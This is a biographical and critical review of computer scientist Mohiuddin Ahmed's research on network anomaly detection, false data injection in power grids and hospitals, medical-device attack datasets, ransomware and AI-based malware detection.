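# Mohiuddin Ahmed: cybersecurity research and public commentary

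## Career, and doctoral research on unusual network traffic, 2012 to 2019

Mohiuddin Ahmed, who goes by Mohi, is an Australian-based computer scientist and Associate Professor in Cyber Security at Adelaide University. His early research dealt with how to find attacks in network traffic records too numerous for anyone to read. He later studied falsified data in medical and power systems, and then ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals data so that the attacker can demand payment.

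Ahmed began his doctorate at UNSW Canberra, the University of New South Wales campus in the Australian capital. His former staff page at Edith Cowan University, *Dr Mohiuddin Ahmed*, lists an international postgraduate scholarship from UNSW Canberra in 2012, its award for high-impact publications in 2015 and a thesis-writing fellowship in 2016, the year he received his doctorate. According to his current Adelaide University profile, *Mohiuddin Ahmed*, he taught at the Canberra Institute of Technology from 2017 to 2019 and joined Edith Cowan University in Perth as a lecturer in 2019. He became a senior lecturer there in 2022 and moved to Adelaide in 2026.

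His best-known award is the 2025 Young Tall Poppy for Western Australia, which the Australian Institute of Policy and Science (AIPS) gives to early-career scientists. AIPS's *Dr Mohiuddin Ahmed* credits him with research on disrupting cybercrime and with training security staff. He was also a finalist for the Australian Information Security Association's researcher of the year in 2023 and for academic of the year at the 2025 Australian AI Awards. He won best-paper prizes at conferences in 2021 and 2023, and Edith Cowan University gave him several prizes for media work.

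Several researchers share Ahmed's name, which complicates any search for his papers. Adelaide University has a second profile, *APrf Mohiuddin Ahmed*, whose long publication list includes other people's articles on group therapy for schizophrenia, going back to 1994, and on the gait of six-legged robots. The list that Edith Cowan University kept for him starts in 2014 and is a safer guide. Rankings on his profiles, such as a place among the world's top 2% of scientists, should be read with the same caution, because a ranking by citations depends on matching papers to the right people.

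### Traffic records and three kinds of anomaly

A network device can log each exchange between two computers as a row in a table. The columns hold the sender's and receiver's addresses, the protocol, and the port at each end. A port is a number that identifies which service should handle the data, such as 80 for ordinary web pages. *MINDS*, an account of an earlier detection system from the University of Minnesota, describes a common format called NetFlow, in which each record covers a one-way flow of packets within a session.

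*Data summarization*, a survey Ahmed (2018) wrote at the Canberra Institute of Technology, gives typical traffic data volumes of 25 gigabytes an hour for a small network and 2.5 terabytes an hour for a large one. At the higher rate, four terabytes of storage fill up in about an hour and a half.

Intrusion detection means monitoring network traffic for attacks. One approach compares traffic with the patterns of known attacks, which works well until a new kind of attack appears. Another, anomaly detection, models normal traffic and raises an alarm when something departs from it. It can catch new attacks, but it also raises false alarms when legitimate users do something unusual.

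Much of Ahmed's early work relies on clustering, which groups similar records without labelled examples. In the most common method, k-means, the user picks the number of groups, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the records. It assigns every record to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its records, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

Ahmed and Mahmood (2015), in *Network Traffic Pattern Analysis Using Improved Information Theoretic Co-clustering*, explain the three usual types of anomaly with everyday examples. A point anomaly is a single record far from the rest, such as a day when a driver who normally uses five litres of fuel uses fifty. A contextual anomaly is a record that is unusual only in its context, such as Christmas-level credit card spending in an ordinary month. A collective anomaly is a group of records that is unusual together,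 although each may look normal alone.

Their main example of a collective anomaly is the denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a server with so many requests that legitimate users cannot get through, even though any single request could have come from a legitimate user.

### The thesis

Ahmed (2016), in *Detecting Rare and Collective Anomalies in Network Traffic Data using Summarization*, observed that anomaly detectors raise more false alarms and need more computation as the data grow. His remedy, developed under the supervision of Abdun Mahmood and Michael Maher, was data summarization, which replaces the large dataset with a much smaller one that keeps its important patterns. The detector then runs on the summary. An analyst or a program can also work on the summary directly, without having to unpack it like a compressed file.

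The Minnesota system also had a summarizing step, but its designers typically applied it to the detector's output so that an analyst could review the alarms in a few screens. Ahmed instead summarized the traffic before it reached the detector. This saves far more computing, but the detector cannot find an attack that the summary has left out.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of 10,000 records are attacks and the summary is a random sample of 1%, or 100 records. Each attack has a 99% chance of being left out, so there is about a 90% chance (0.99 to the tenth power) that the detector would be searching a summary with no attacks in it.

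Clustering the records first can help. If it puts the ten attacks into a group of 50 records, and the summary takes 20 records from that group, the chance of missing all ten drops to about 0.3%. But the gain disappears if the clustering scatters the attacks among thousands of normal records.

The thesis proposes several methods that combine sampling with clustering. *An Efficient Technique for Network Traffic Summarization using Multiview Clustering* (Ahmed, Mahmood and Maher, 2015) describes one of them in detail. Earlier methods often used cluster centres as the summary. A centre is an average, so it may not match any real record. For example, the average of port 80 (web) and port 443 (secure web) is 261.5, which is not a real port. Ahmed and his supervisors therefore used original records in their summaries.

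They first split the columns into four groups: basic connection details, timing, the history of the receiving host, and the content of the packets. They ran k-means separately on each group with k set to two, which gave eight clusters. The idea is that a record can look ordinary in its timing but strange in its content, and clustering all the columns together may blur the difference.

Next they used the textbook formula n = (z × σ / E)² to calculate how many records to take from each cluster. The standard deviation, σ, measures how widely the values spread; E is the error they would tolerate in the average; and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With E set to 1, as in their experiment, a standard deviation of 10 requires about 384 records. A varied cluster therefore contributes more records than a uniform one, and the user does not have to guess a size for the summary.

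Finally, they drew the records by systematic sampling, which takes every kth record after a random start. For example, starting at record 2 with a step of 5 selects records 2, 7, 12 and so on. They then merged the samples from all eight clusters to form the summary.

They tested the method on NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of the KDD Cup 1999 benchmark, and compared it with ordinary k-means using the same sampling step and with random selection.

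| Method | Original records per summary record | Information loss | Interestingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-view clustering | 47.62 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Ordinary clustering | 169.07 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
| Random selection | 169.07 | 0.94 | 0.003 |

Information loss compares the values missing from the summary with those present in it, and interestingness is a score that emphasizes diversity. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that their approach was better on both. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because their summary was about three and a half times as large as the others, and a larger summary will usually lose less whatever the method. Ordinary clustering did no better than picking records at random, which they attributed partly to the two summaries being the same size. None of these scores measures how many attacks survived into the summary, which is what a network manager would care about.

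The thesis did test detection, and Ahmed reported significant improvements in accuracy and running time on a wide range of benchmark datasets. He developed the idea further at Edith Cowan in *Intelligent big data summarization for rare anomaly detection* (Ahmed, 2019), which introduced a sampling method based on the Chernoff bound, a formula that gives an upper limit on the chance that a random sample's make-up differs greatly from that of the whole. On twelve benchmark traffic datasets, detection from the summary gave better true-positive and false-positive rates than detection from the full data, and took less time. That is a stronger claim than saving time with a small loss of accuracy, and the detection results are a much better test than the scores in the 2015 paper.

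Floods, by contrast, are easy to sample but hard for some detectors to recognise. If 3,000 near-identical flood records were added to the illustrative network above, even a crude sample would contain plenty of them. But detectors that rely on clustering usually flag a record only if it fits no cluster, lies far from its cluster's centre, or belongs to a small, sparse cluster. The flood records form a large, dense cluster and lie close to its centre, so a detector that looks for rare records treats them as normal.

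Ahmed and Mahmood showed how badly the usual assumption can fail. Researchers commonly take it that most connections are normal and only a few malicious. In the full training data of KDD Cup 1999, the benchmark they used, denial-of-service attacks make up 79% of the records and normal traffic about 20%. (These proportions describe a constructed dataset. A real network on an ordinary day looks nothing like that.)

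They used co-clustering, which groups rows and columns at the same time to find both similar records and the columns that make them similar. They extended an existing algorithm to handle categories such as the protocol, whose values have no numerical distance between them. They also proposed choosing columns by counting how many values attack and normal records share in each and comparing how widely the two sets of values spread. This method keeps the columns with little overlap and a large difference in spread. They reported detecting denial-of-service attacks more accurately than existing techniques did on the same benchmark.

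Choosing the columns requires records already labelled as attack or normal, and Ahmed wrote in his 2018 survey that such labels are not available for practical network traffic. An operator could choose the columns once using old labelled data and hope that they still suit the next attack, but this gives up some of the appeal of a method that needs no labelled examples.

The technique in Ahmed's thesis that did best on floods used the Hurst parameter, which measures how long fluctuations in a series persist. At 0.5, past fluctuations do not help predict later ones, while closer to 1, busy spells tend to follow busy spells. Ahmed found that the technique beat existing detectors on accuracy and false positives for both collective and rare anomalies. Titova, Klots and colleagues also built a detection method on the Hurst parameter in *Intrusion detection based on fractal analysis of network traffic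 anomalies*, because network traffic is self-similar, meaning that its bursts look alike over short and long periods.

Ahmed combined his solutions for rare attacks and for floods in one framework, then studied streaming data, which a system processes once and cannot store indefinitely. A standard tool is the reservoir, a fixed number of slots in which new records replace old ones at random. Like the 1% sample, it can miss rare attacks. If ten of 10,000 records are attacks, a reservoir of 100 will probably contain none of them. Ahmed's stream summaries, which used template matching and distances between pairs of records, retained more anomalies than existing techniques.

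### The 2016 survey and its revision

Ahmed's most influential work from these years is *A survey of network anomaly detection techniques* (2016), written with Mahmood and J. Hu. It sorts the techniques into four classes. Classification methods learn from labelled examples. Statistical methods model normal behaviour and flag whatever is improbable under the model. Methods from information theory look for records that add disorder to the data, and clustering methods look for records or groups that do not fit with the rest.

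The survey also matched types of attack to types of anomaly, classing denial of service as a collective anomaly. Such matching appealed to other researchers because it offers a rule for choosing a detector, which is to pick a method suited to the anomaly type of the attack they fear. *A Combination of Temporal Sequence Learning and Data Description for Anomaly-based NIDS* (2019), by another group, also treats denial of service as a collective anomaly and classes repeated password guessing as a point anomaly.

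Password guessing shows why the rule is unreliable, since a single attack can produce more than one type of anomaly. One failed login is not unusual, but five hundred in a row form a collective anomaly. If the attacker then logs in at three in the morning to an account normally used only during office hours, that login is a contextual anomaly.

Riddell, Ahmed and Haskell-Dowland (2022) later challenged the rule in *Establishment and mapping of heterogeneous anomalies in network intrusion datasets*, arguing that findings on hybrid anomalies do not support assigning each attack to exactly one of the three types. They proposed mixed types and a method that maps attacks to them without labelled examples, and their initial results on public intrusion datasets supported four such types. In a master's thesis supervised by Ahmed, *Heterogeneous anomaly detection from network traffic streams using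 data summarization*, Riddell (2022) applied the idea to summaries of traffic streams. Riddell also found shortcomings in the existing measures for judging a summary, which fits the doubts about the 2015 results.

Other researchers had already begun to check the matching against data. For *On the educated selection of unsupervised algorithms via attacks and anomaly classes* (2020), they inspected known attack datasets to see which classes of anomaly the attacks produce, then injected anomalies of different classes into databases to learn which algorithms suit each class.

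*Unsupervised Feature Construction for Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (2025) still uses the three basic types of anomaly, and gives a sudden drop in a website's traffic after a denial-of-service attack as an example of the collective type. But knowing an anomaly's type helps less in choosing a detection method than researchers once hoped. *MSAD* (2025) compared ways to choose a detector for data recorded over time, and in its experiments the most accurate model differed from one series to the next even when the anomalies were of the same type. Those series come from many fields besides networking, so the result does not directly test Ahmed's survey, but it suggests that matching each attack to an anomaly type, and each type to a method, is too simple.

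### Old benchmark traffic

A more basic objection is that the data was old. KDD Cup 1999 derives from traffic that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory produced in 1998 for a US military research programme, so it was about 17 years old when Ahmed and Mahmood used it. They conceded that it was outdated but argued that its attack categories were still relevant, that labelled traffic was scarce, and that everyone else used it as a benchmark. NSL-KDD fixes some of its known flaws but is based on the same traffic.

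These are fair reasons for using the data to compare methods, but they give little reason to expect the same accuracy on a modern network. Some columns, for example, come from packet contents, which encryption now hides in most web traffic.

The problem affects many research groups. Hindy, in *A Taxonomy of Network Threats and the Effect of Current Datasets*, examined how the shortcomings of available datasets affect the detectors built with them, and noted that current tools often fail to adapt to changing networks and new attacks. Researchers do now have many datasets to choose from, though. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) covers 89 public datasets released up to 2023, the most of any such survey to its authors' knowledge, and compares their flaws, their popularity and 13 properties. Ahmed's own group had switched to newer data by 2022, when he, Rashid and Islam tested a detector for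 rare anomalies on UNSW-NB15. Designers of neural-network detectors still report results on NSL-KDD alongside more recent datasets.

As of 2026, the thesis belongs to an earlier stage of the field. It is still necessary to shrink traffic data before analysing it, and still difficult to spot a flood whose parts all look normal. However, the accuracy figures from that period need a new test before anyone applies them to a present-day network.

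Ahmed returned to clustering in 2020 with a survey of the k-means algorithm, written with Seraj and Islam, that also compares the performance of different versions. It has become his most cited paper. In late 2026 Adelaide University listed 1,654 citations for it in Scopus and 1,166 in Web of Science, compared with 1,619 and 1,023 for the 2016 survey of network anomaly detection. His own methods have been cited far less. Scopus lists 10 citations for the four-view summarization paper, 23 for the co-clustering paper and 19 for the 2019 sampling method. Surveys generally collect more citations than methods do, but a gap this wide suggests that other researchers know his early work mainly through his surveys.

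## Falsified data, attack datasets and edited books, from 2019

At Edith Cowan University, Ahmed worked increasingly on false data injection, in which an attacker feeds a system falsified readings so that it makes wrong decisions. The traffic carrying these readings may look ordinary. The term comes from research on power grids, where it has a precise mathematical meaning. Ahmed uses it much more broadly, which affects how far the grid research applies to hospitals.

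### False data injection in power grids

The control centre of a power grid cannot measure everything it needs to know. It has to work out the state of the grid, such as the voltage at each junction, from the readings of many meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, use a standard simplified model of this process:

z = Hx + e

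Here z is the list of meter readings, x is the list of unknown quantities, and e is the list of meter errors. H is a table of numbers that depends on the grid's wiring and the electrical properties of its lines.

There are more meters than unknowns, so the control centre can check the readings against one another. It finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, then calculates Hx̂, what the meters should have shown if x̂ were correct. The residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, is the distance between the actual and expected readings. If it exceeds a threshold, the operators assume at least one meter is wrong.

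Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity and both read 10. The best estimate is 10 and the residual is zero. If an attacker raises one sensor to 12, the estimate moves to 11, but each reading now differs from the estimate by 1, which the check can catch. If the attacker adds 2 to both sensors, the estimate becomes 12 and the residual is still zero.

The general attack works the same way. The attacker picks any error c to put into the estimate, and adds a = Hc to the readings. The best-fit estimate then moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

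‖(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖

The two Hc terms cancel, so the residual is unchanged. If the original readings would have passed the check, the false ones pass too. A stricter threshold does not help, because it would reject the original readings just as often.

The attacker needs to know H and alter the right meters. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that these are strong requirements, since grid operators do not usually make such information easy to get. But in simulations of a standard test grid with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, an attacker needed to compromise only 10 meters in most cases to put a chosen error into one quantity. In the two-sensor example, the operator could defend against the attack by physically protecting one sensor, because the attacker could then no longer make the two agree on a false value.

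### From power grids to hospitals

Ahmed and Barkat Ullah took up the idea in a 2018 conference paper, *False data injection attacks in healthcare*. Ahmed and Pathan drew on its scenarios and added others in *False data injection attack (FDIA)* (2020). A falsified blood pressure reading could lead to the wrong treatment, and a small change to the monitors during an operation could kill the patient. Someone could insert a record of surgery that never took place and claim the insurance money. An attacker could also alter a dental scan or an image of a possible tumour. Outside medicine, Ahmed and Pathan mention credit scores, university grades and sensor data from a military drone.

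Their formula is FD = D + F, where D is the original data and F is what the attacker injects. F can stand for deleting data, changing it or adding fake records. Unlike the grid formula, this one does not describe how the false data escape detection, and it covers almost any tampering with data.

Broadening the term makes sense, because a doctor who acts on a false record can do harm however the record came to be false. But the defences seem harder to adapt to other fields than Ahmed and Pathan expected. They list about a dozen, most of them designed for power grids, and thought researchers could adapt them with little effort. Many of these methods compare related measurements, or compare a measurement with its own past. This could work for a heart rate, which a hospital may measure with two devices at once, but it will not work for a blood group. If an attacker changes a patient's blood group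 from O+ to O−, the new value is also normal, and no equation connects it to the rest of the record.

Blockchain is one of the few defences on the list that do not depend on such comparisons. It keeps linked copies of records on several computers, so nobody can change one copy unnoticed. Ahmed had proposed a version for medical images, called iChain, in 2019. Such a system can show that an image was altered after it was stored, but not whether it was genuine when it was added.

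### Three ways to score a defence

Ahmed and Pathan also argued that the usual scores for attack detectors do not suit false data injection, and proposed three new ones. All are fractions from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Vulnerability identification is the number of exploited weaknesses that the defence finds, divided by the total number exploited. If an attacker exploits three weaknesses and the defence finds one, the score is 1/3.

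Impact identification is the number of falsified items found divided by the total number falsified. In their example, an attacker changes one patient's HIV status, another's age and a third's blood group. A defence that finds two of the three changes scores 2/3.

Data imputation is the proportion of falsified items that the defence restores to their original values. Restoring all three gives a score of 1.

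The first and third scores cover two things that a hospital wants and detector research often ignores, which are finding out how the intruder got in and getting the correct records back. The second is the ordinary true-positive rate (the share of attacks that a detector catches) applied to individual pieces of data, so it is less new than it looks. A program could also score a perfect 1 on it by marking every record in the hospital as false. Ahmed and Pathan kept the false-positive rate as a secondary measure, but here it needs to be a primary one, because staff would soon ignore a system that raised constant alarms about patient records.

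The third score has a different problem, because restoring a blood group requires a trustworthy copy of the original, and anyone with such a copy can find the change by comparing it with the altered data. The score also weights all errors equally, so a wrong age counts as much as a wrong HIV status.

The scores are of little use without data to calculate them on. Ahmed and Pathan classed false data injection as a contextual anomaly. They checked 14 benchmark sets of network traffic and found contextual anomalies in only one, KDD Cup 1999, where they were probes, or scans for weak points in a network. Probes do not falsify anything, so even that set was not really suitable for calculating the scores.

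### ECU-IoHT and connected medical devices

Ahmed was already collecting his own data when that paper came out. Ahmed, Sikos and Haskell-Dowland (2020) report collecting it from 24 February to 12 June 2020 to create a public dataset of attacks on the "Internet of Health Things", or medical devices connected to a network. They blamed the lack of such datasets mainly on privacy concerns, which a laboratory network avoids because it involves no real patients.

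The set-up included sensors for temperature, blood pressure and heart rate, according to Alalwany, Alsharif and colleagues (2025), in *Stacking Ensemble Deep Learning for Real-Time Intrusion Detection in IoMT Environments*. The attacks were aimed at the medical devices and at phones and computers on the same network. The result, ECU-IoHT, has 111,207 records, which Vijayakumar, Pradeep and colleagues (2023), in *Enhanced Cyber Attack Detection Process for Internet of Health Things (IoHT) Devices*, break down by type:

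| Type of traffic | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Smurf attack | 77,920 | 70.1% |
| Normal | 23,453 | 21.1% |
| Port scan | 6,836 | 6.1% |
| ARP spoofing | 2,359 | 2.1% |
| Other denial of service | 639 | 0.6% |

In a Smurf attack, the attacker floods the victim by tricking many machines into replying to it at once. The attack dates from the 1990s, and routers have long blocked the classic form by default. A port scan looks for services that might be open to attack. In ARP spoofing, one machine on a local network poses as another so that traffic passes through it.

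None of these categories is false data injection. ARP spoofing could let an attacker alter readings, but the dataset does not label any readings as altered. It is therefore useful for finding intruders on a medical network, a slightly different problem from the one Ahmed and Pathan had described. WUSTL-EHMS-2020, a dataset another group built at about the same time, is closer to their problem. It combines network traffic with patients' heart rate and blood oxygen readings and includes data-injection attacks, though it has only 16,318 records.

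In *ECU-IoHT*, Ahmed, Byreddy and colleagues (2021) tested common anomaly detectors on the new data. Nearest-neighbour detectors found attacks better than clustering, statistical and kernel-based ones. A nearest-neighbour detector compares each record with the few records most like it, and may flag a record that lies in a much emptier region than its neighbours do. The result is slightly awkward for Ahmed's earlier work, which relied heavily on clustering.

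Other researchers soon began using the dataset. In late 2026 Adelaide University listed 136 Scopus citations for the ECU-IoHT paper, far more than for any of the traffic-summarization methods from his thesis years. Most of the later studies trained a model on labelled records and reported very high accuracy. Vijayakumar and colleagues reported 99.85% with a small neural network with two hidden layers of eight units each. Alalwany and colleagues combined several models and reported 99.3% accuracy in identifying the type of attack.

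These percentages are less impressive than they sound. A program that labelled every record as a Smurf attack would be right 70% of the time. One that missed all 639 records in the smallest category, other denial-of-service attacks, but classified everything else correctly would score 99.4%. Tarish, Hassan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leakage-free evaluation of task-aware Nyström sampling for IoMT intrusion detection* that the neural network with 99.85% accuracy caught only about 60% of those attacks.

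Their main concern is data leakage, which happens when information from the test records influences the training and indirectly helps the model on the test. For example, a researcher might choose the most useful columns using the whole dataset before setting test records aside. Tarish and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies that used ECU-IoHT, and none documented separating the test records first, though this does not prove that leakage occurred in any of them. With strict separation, Tarish and colleagues' method reached 96.39%, but they also used a simpler model and a version of the file with only four columns (source, destination, protocol and length), so leakage may not explain the whole difference.

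The 77,920 Smurf records come from a handful of laboratory machines over a short period, so many of them must be nearly identical. Even with strict separation, a random split would leave almost every test record with a close copy in the training data. A model that sees the source column may also learn which machine the attacker used, which won't help in a hospital where the attacker's machine is unknown. It would be better to train the model on one network and test it on another.

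In 2024, the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity (CIC) released a larger dataset, with 18 attacks on 40 real and simulated medical devices. *FedLC-Trans*, a 2026 study that uses both this dataset and ECU-IoHT, reports about 1.4 million records in it, more than twelve times as many as in ECU-IoHT. But about 60% of those records are flood attacks, so the larger dataset has much the same imbalance, and a model can still score well overall while missing the rarer attacks.

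### Drones

Ahmed's second dataset covers what he calls the "Internet of Flying Things". *ECU-IoFT* (Ahmed, Cox and colleagues, 2022) concerns the cheap consumer drones that schools increasingly use for science and engineering projects, often without knowing the risks to students and staff. Ahmed and Pathan had complained in 2020 that drone makers, rushing to meet demand, may have left "the digital door unlocked".

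This use of the idea was more modest and more practical than the military scenario in the 2020 paper. A university can buy a consumer drone and attack it legally in a laboratory, and a school can use the results to choose a different model. But a weakness in one cheap drone is little evidence that a military aircraft with encrypted links is vulnerable.

The drone paper has had less influence than the medical one, with 34 Scopus citations. Researchers can now also use data from ISOT (2024), a research group at the University of Victoria in Canada, which recorded 10 hours of normal drone traffic and 14 hours of anomalous traffic. The recorded attacks include intercepting the video, replaying old messages and injecting instructions to the drone. The last of these is close to false data injection. Such attacks are hard to study by volume because they can leave so little data. The raw recording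 of injected instructions takes up 8 megabytes, compared with 5.76 gigabytes for a single type of flood.

### Back to the power grid

By 2025 Ahmed had returned to power grids, where research on false data injection began. Hui, Karumba, Chau and Ahmed studied smart inverters in *Destabilizing Power Grid and Energy Market by Cyberattacks on Smart Inverters*, a 2025 conference paper that followed a 2024 review of threats to the same devices. An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels or a battery into the alternating current that the grid uses, and a smart one can change its output in response to remote commands. The attack that Liu, Ning and Reiter described gives the control centre false information about a healthy grid, whereas an attacker who controls inverters can change the actual supply of electricity. One household's inverter makes no difference to a national grid, so the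 danger depends on whether an attacker can reach a great many at once.

Griffiths, Ahmed and Islam (2025) released a dataset of traffic from a phasor measurement unit to a concentrator. The unit records the size and timing of the electrical wave at one point in the grid, and the concentrator gathers such measurements. The dataset contains normal traffic and two kinds of attack, one of which is false data injection. *Dataset for integrity attacks on time synchronized synchrophasor data* (Griffiths, Ahmed and Islam, 2026), published in the journal *Scientific Data*, describes the dataset.

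The other is the time synchronization attack, which makes the device's clock wrong. The device still measures the wave correctly but attaches the wrong time to it. In a 50-hertz grid such as Australia's, the wave completes a 360-degree cycle every 20 milliseconds, so a clock error of one millisecond shifts the apparent angle by 18 degrees. Operators compare angles at different places to judge how power is flowing between them, so a wrong clock can mislead them as badly as a false reading.

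Phasor measurement units are a well-chosen target. Liu and colleagues noted in 2009 that engineers were adding them to grids partly to make bad readings easier to detect. If attackers can falsify the new measurements too, the extra checks are much less useful.

The dataset, however, records only one measurement unit communicating with one concentrator, whereas the attack in the 2009 paper depends on changing several meters' readings together so that they remain consistent. A detector trained on this data could learn to recognize tampered messages on a single link, but not coordinated falsification across the grid.

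*FDIA-SyntheticMicroGrid* (2026), a simulated dataset, has two million rows for four model grids with 5 to 30 junctions and covers thirty combinations of false data injection. The data shortage that Ahmed and Pathan described in 2020 is therefore much less severe for power grids. Altered medical records like those in their examples, with a changed blood group or HIV status, remain harder to find in public datasets.

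### Edited books

Ahmed has also edited a steady stream of books. A short biography in the *Journal of Information Warfare*, from his time as a lecturer in Perth, already mentions volumes on data analytics, security analytics and blockchain. The main ones since then are these:

| Year | Title | Publisher | Co-editors | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Security* | Springer | Islam, Anwar, Moustafa, Pathan | AI systems whose security decisions people can understand |
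| 2023 | *Cybersecurity for Smart Cities* | Springer | Haskell-Dowland | Protecting connected city services |
| 2024 | *Ransomware Evolution* | CRC Press | None | How ransomware has changed and how to resist it |
| 2024 | *Psybersecurity* | CRC Press | Guidetti, Speelman | Psychology and human behaviour in cyber defence |
| 2025 | *Cybersecurity for Internet of Health Things* | CRC Press | Choudhury | Security of connected medical devices |

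The editor of such a book typically chooses the subject, finds authors for the chapters, arranges reviews and writes a preface. Each chapter's findings are its authors' work, so these books are better evidence of Ahmed's interests and contacts than of his own discoveries.

Ahmed's share of the writing in the books he edited varies a great deal. In the paperback of *Cybersecurity for Smart Cities*, Ahmed and Haskell-Dowland (2024) promise a broad view of the subject, from basics such as device settings and software updates to new research. According to Edith Cowan University's publication list, Ahmed co-wrote six of the chapters, on topics that include cyberbullying, misinformation and ambulance management. These fill 99 of the book's 204 pages, so it is partly a collection of work by Ahmed and his collaborators, and less of an independent survey than a reader might expect. He co-wrote only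 one chapter each in *Ransomware Evolution* and *Psybersecurity*.

Moonsamy, Ahmed, Guidetti and Rashid wrote both of those chapters. "The Human Firewall", in *Ransomware Evolution*, is about reducing the risk to critical infrastructure through the people who work there. The opening chapter of *Psybersecurity* combines human factors with "systemic resilience", the ability of a whole organisation to withstand an attack and keep working.

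The second idea is needed because even good training cannot prevent every mistake. Suppose each trained employee has only a 1% chance of falling for a convincing fake message. If an attacker sends it to 1,000 employees, and each decides independently, at least one will almost certainly be fooled. Training is still worthwhile because it leads to fewer break-ins and faster reports of them, but a hospital or power company must also be able to survive a break-in when someone is fooled.

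Other researchers rarely cite these books. Ahmed's most cited chapter in the five, "Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Sustainable Smart Healthcare", co-written with Zubair, has 19 Scopus citations. The two chapters on human factors have two citations in total. Edited books often reach students and practitioners who do not write papers, so citations may understate their use, but these five have clearly mattered less to research than ECU-IoHT.

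In 2026 Ahmed co-wrote two chapters of another Springer book, *Cyber Espionage and National Security Challenges: Cyber Wargaming for Critical Infrastructures*. Cyber wargaming means rehearsing attacks before they happen, and Ahmed has also applied it to ransomware.

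## Ransomware and detecting malware with AI, 2022 to 2026

Early ransomware gangs usually made money by encrypting a victim's files, which makes them unreadable, and selling the decryption key. An organisation with good backups could refuse to pay, wipe its machines and restore everything. From about 2019, groups such as Maze also copied the data before encrypting it and threatened to publish it, a tactic known as double extortion. Backups do not prevent publication, and a victim who pays cannot check that the gang has deleted its copy.

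Edith Cowan University's publication list includes two papers Ahmed co-wrote on newer forms of ransomware. "Ransomware 2.0: an emerging threat to national security" (2022), with Bachmann, Barkat Ullah and Barnett, is an eight-page article in the *Australian Journal of Defence and Strategic Studies*. "Ransomware 2.0" is a security-industry name for double extortion, which combines encryption with data theft and was already in use by criminals by 2022. "Ransomware 3.0 – A Weapon for Next Generation Information Warfare" (2023), with Rashid and Pathan, is a conference paper. The 3.0 label has no settled technical meaning, and "next generation" is a forecast. Information warfare is the use of information against an opponent, often on behalf of a state, so the title presents ransomware as a weapon of conflict as well as a crime.

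Gaber, Ahmed and Janicke (2024) observed in *Zero Day Ransomware Detection with Pulse* that ransomware gangs had added data theft to their tactics, which often brought larger ransoms than encryption alone. They cited a survey by the security company Sophos in which ransomware had hit 59% of 5,000 organisations in 2023, with an average demand of US$4.3 million. They also predicted that malware would probably soon use AI, and that ransomware could adapt its encryption as it ran, making it harder to detect, but they offered no measurements to support this.

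Ahmed also edited the book *Ransomware Evolution*. In 2023, he and four co-authors presented RansomCoin, a dataset for studying transactions in cryptocurrency, which is how ransoms are usually paid. His main technical work on the subject is a series of papers on detecting malware with AI.

### Ahmed's role and the 2024 review

Matthew Gaber, then a doctoral student at Edith Cowan University, led this work. The record of Gaber's thesis (2025) lists Ahmed as first supervisor and Helge Janicke as second. According to both detection papers, Gaber had the idea, ran the experiments and wrote the main text, while Ahmed and Janicke helped supervise. The papers are therefore good evidence of the research Ahmed guided, but Gaber is mainly responsible for the strengths and weaknesses of their methods.

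The series began with a literature review, *Malware detection with artificial intelligence*, in which Gaber, Ahmed and Janicke (2024) examined five factors that affect how good a detector is: the sophistication of the malware, the analysis technique, the collection of samples, the choice of features (the measurements a model learns from), and the type of model.

Antivirus companies have traditionally relied on signatures, which are distinctive sequences of bytes from known malware. AI models can recognise malware that nobody has analysed yet, but they need training data, and the review found problems with both of the usual sources.

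Static analysis inspects a file without running it. It is fast, but malware authors commonly disguise their code. Dynamic analysis runs the file in a controlled environment and records what it does. Disguise matters less here because the code still has to run, but the method takes more computing power, and a lot of malware behaves differently when it detects that it is being observed. Gaber and colleagues warned that poor features and poor datasets can together produce a model that is highly accurate on only one dataset. This warning also applies to their own later results.

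The review has been cited much more than the papers on the detectors, though it was also published at least a year earlier. In late 2026, Adelaide University listed 147 Scopus citations for the review, 24 for Pulse, three for Alpha and two for Peekaboo.

### Peekaboo: recording what malware does

In *Defeating evasive malware with Peekaboo*, Gaber, Ahmed and Janicke (2025) presented Peekaboo, a tool to counter malware that hides from analysis. It uses dynamic binary instrumentation, which inserts extra code into a program while it runs. A researcher can then record each instruction and control the information the program receives about its surroundings. For example, if malware checks for signs of an analysis tool, a tool of this kind can return the result an ordinary computer would give.

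If malware stays quiet in the laboratory, a model trained on recordings of it learns what quiet malware looks like and may miss the same program when it attacks a real computer.

The team assembled 20,500 Windows programs, 18,527 malicious and 1,973 harmless, and ran each for up to 15 minutes. Peekaboo recorded the network traffic and every assembly instruction the processor carried out. Assembly is the human-readable form of a processor's most basic commands, such as copying a value or jumping to another part of the program. Peekaboo counters 97 evasive techniques, according to the Pulse paper.

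Gaber and colleagues reported that Peekaboo covered more evasive techniques than any other tool and was the only one that measured how many samples started and finished. This measurement is useful because a sample that crashes after two seconds provides very little information about its behavior. Peekaboo could still miss a technique that nobody has described.

### Pulse: treating code as language

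Pulse uses Peekaboo's recordings to detect ransomware. It treats each instruction as a word and each function (a block of code that does one job) as a sentence, then classifies the sentences with a Transformer, the neural network design behind large language models.

Gaber and colleagues used Zipf's law to justify the analogy between instructions and language. In ordinary language, a few words are extremely common and most are rare, in a regular pattern, and they found a similar pattern in the instructions. This is suggestive at best, because things that aren't languages, such as city populations, also follow Zipf's law. The better argument for using a Transformer is that the order and context of instructions matter, and Transformers handle both well.

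Peekaboo runs a program and records its instructions, which a script then cuts into functions. The script joins each instruction to the values it acts on, so that "mov esp, esi" becomes the single word "movespesi". It also replaces many memory addresses with a placeholder, because they vary from run to run and would otherwise add thousands of useless words to the vocabulary. The Transformer labels each function as malicious or benign. Finally, a support vector machine classifies the whole program from its number of functions and the percentage labelled malicious, using a straight line to separate malicious from benign programs.

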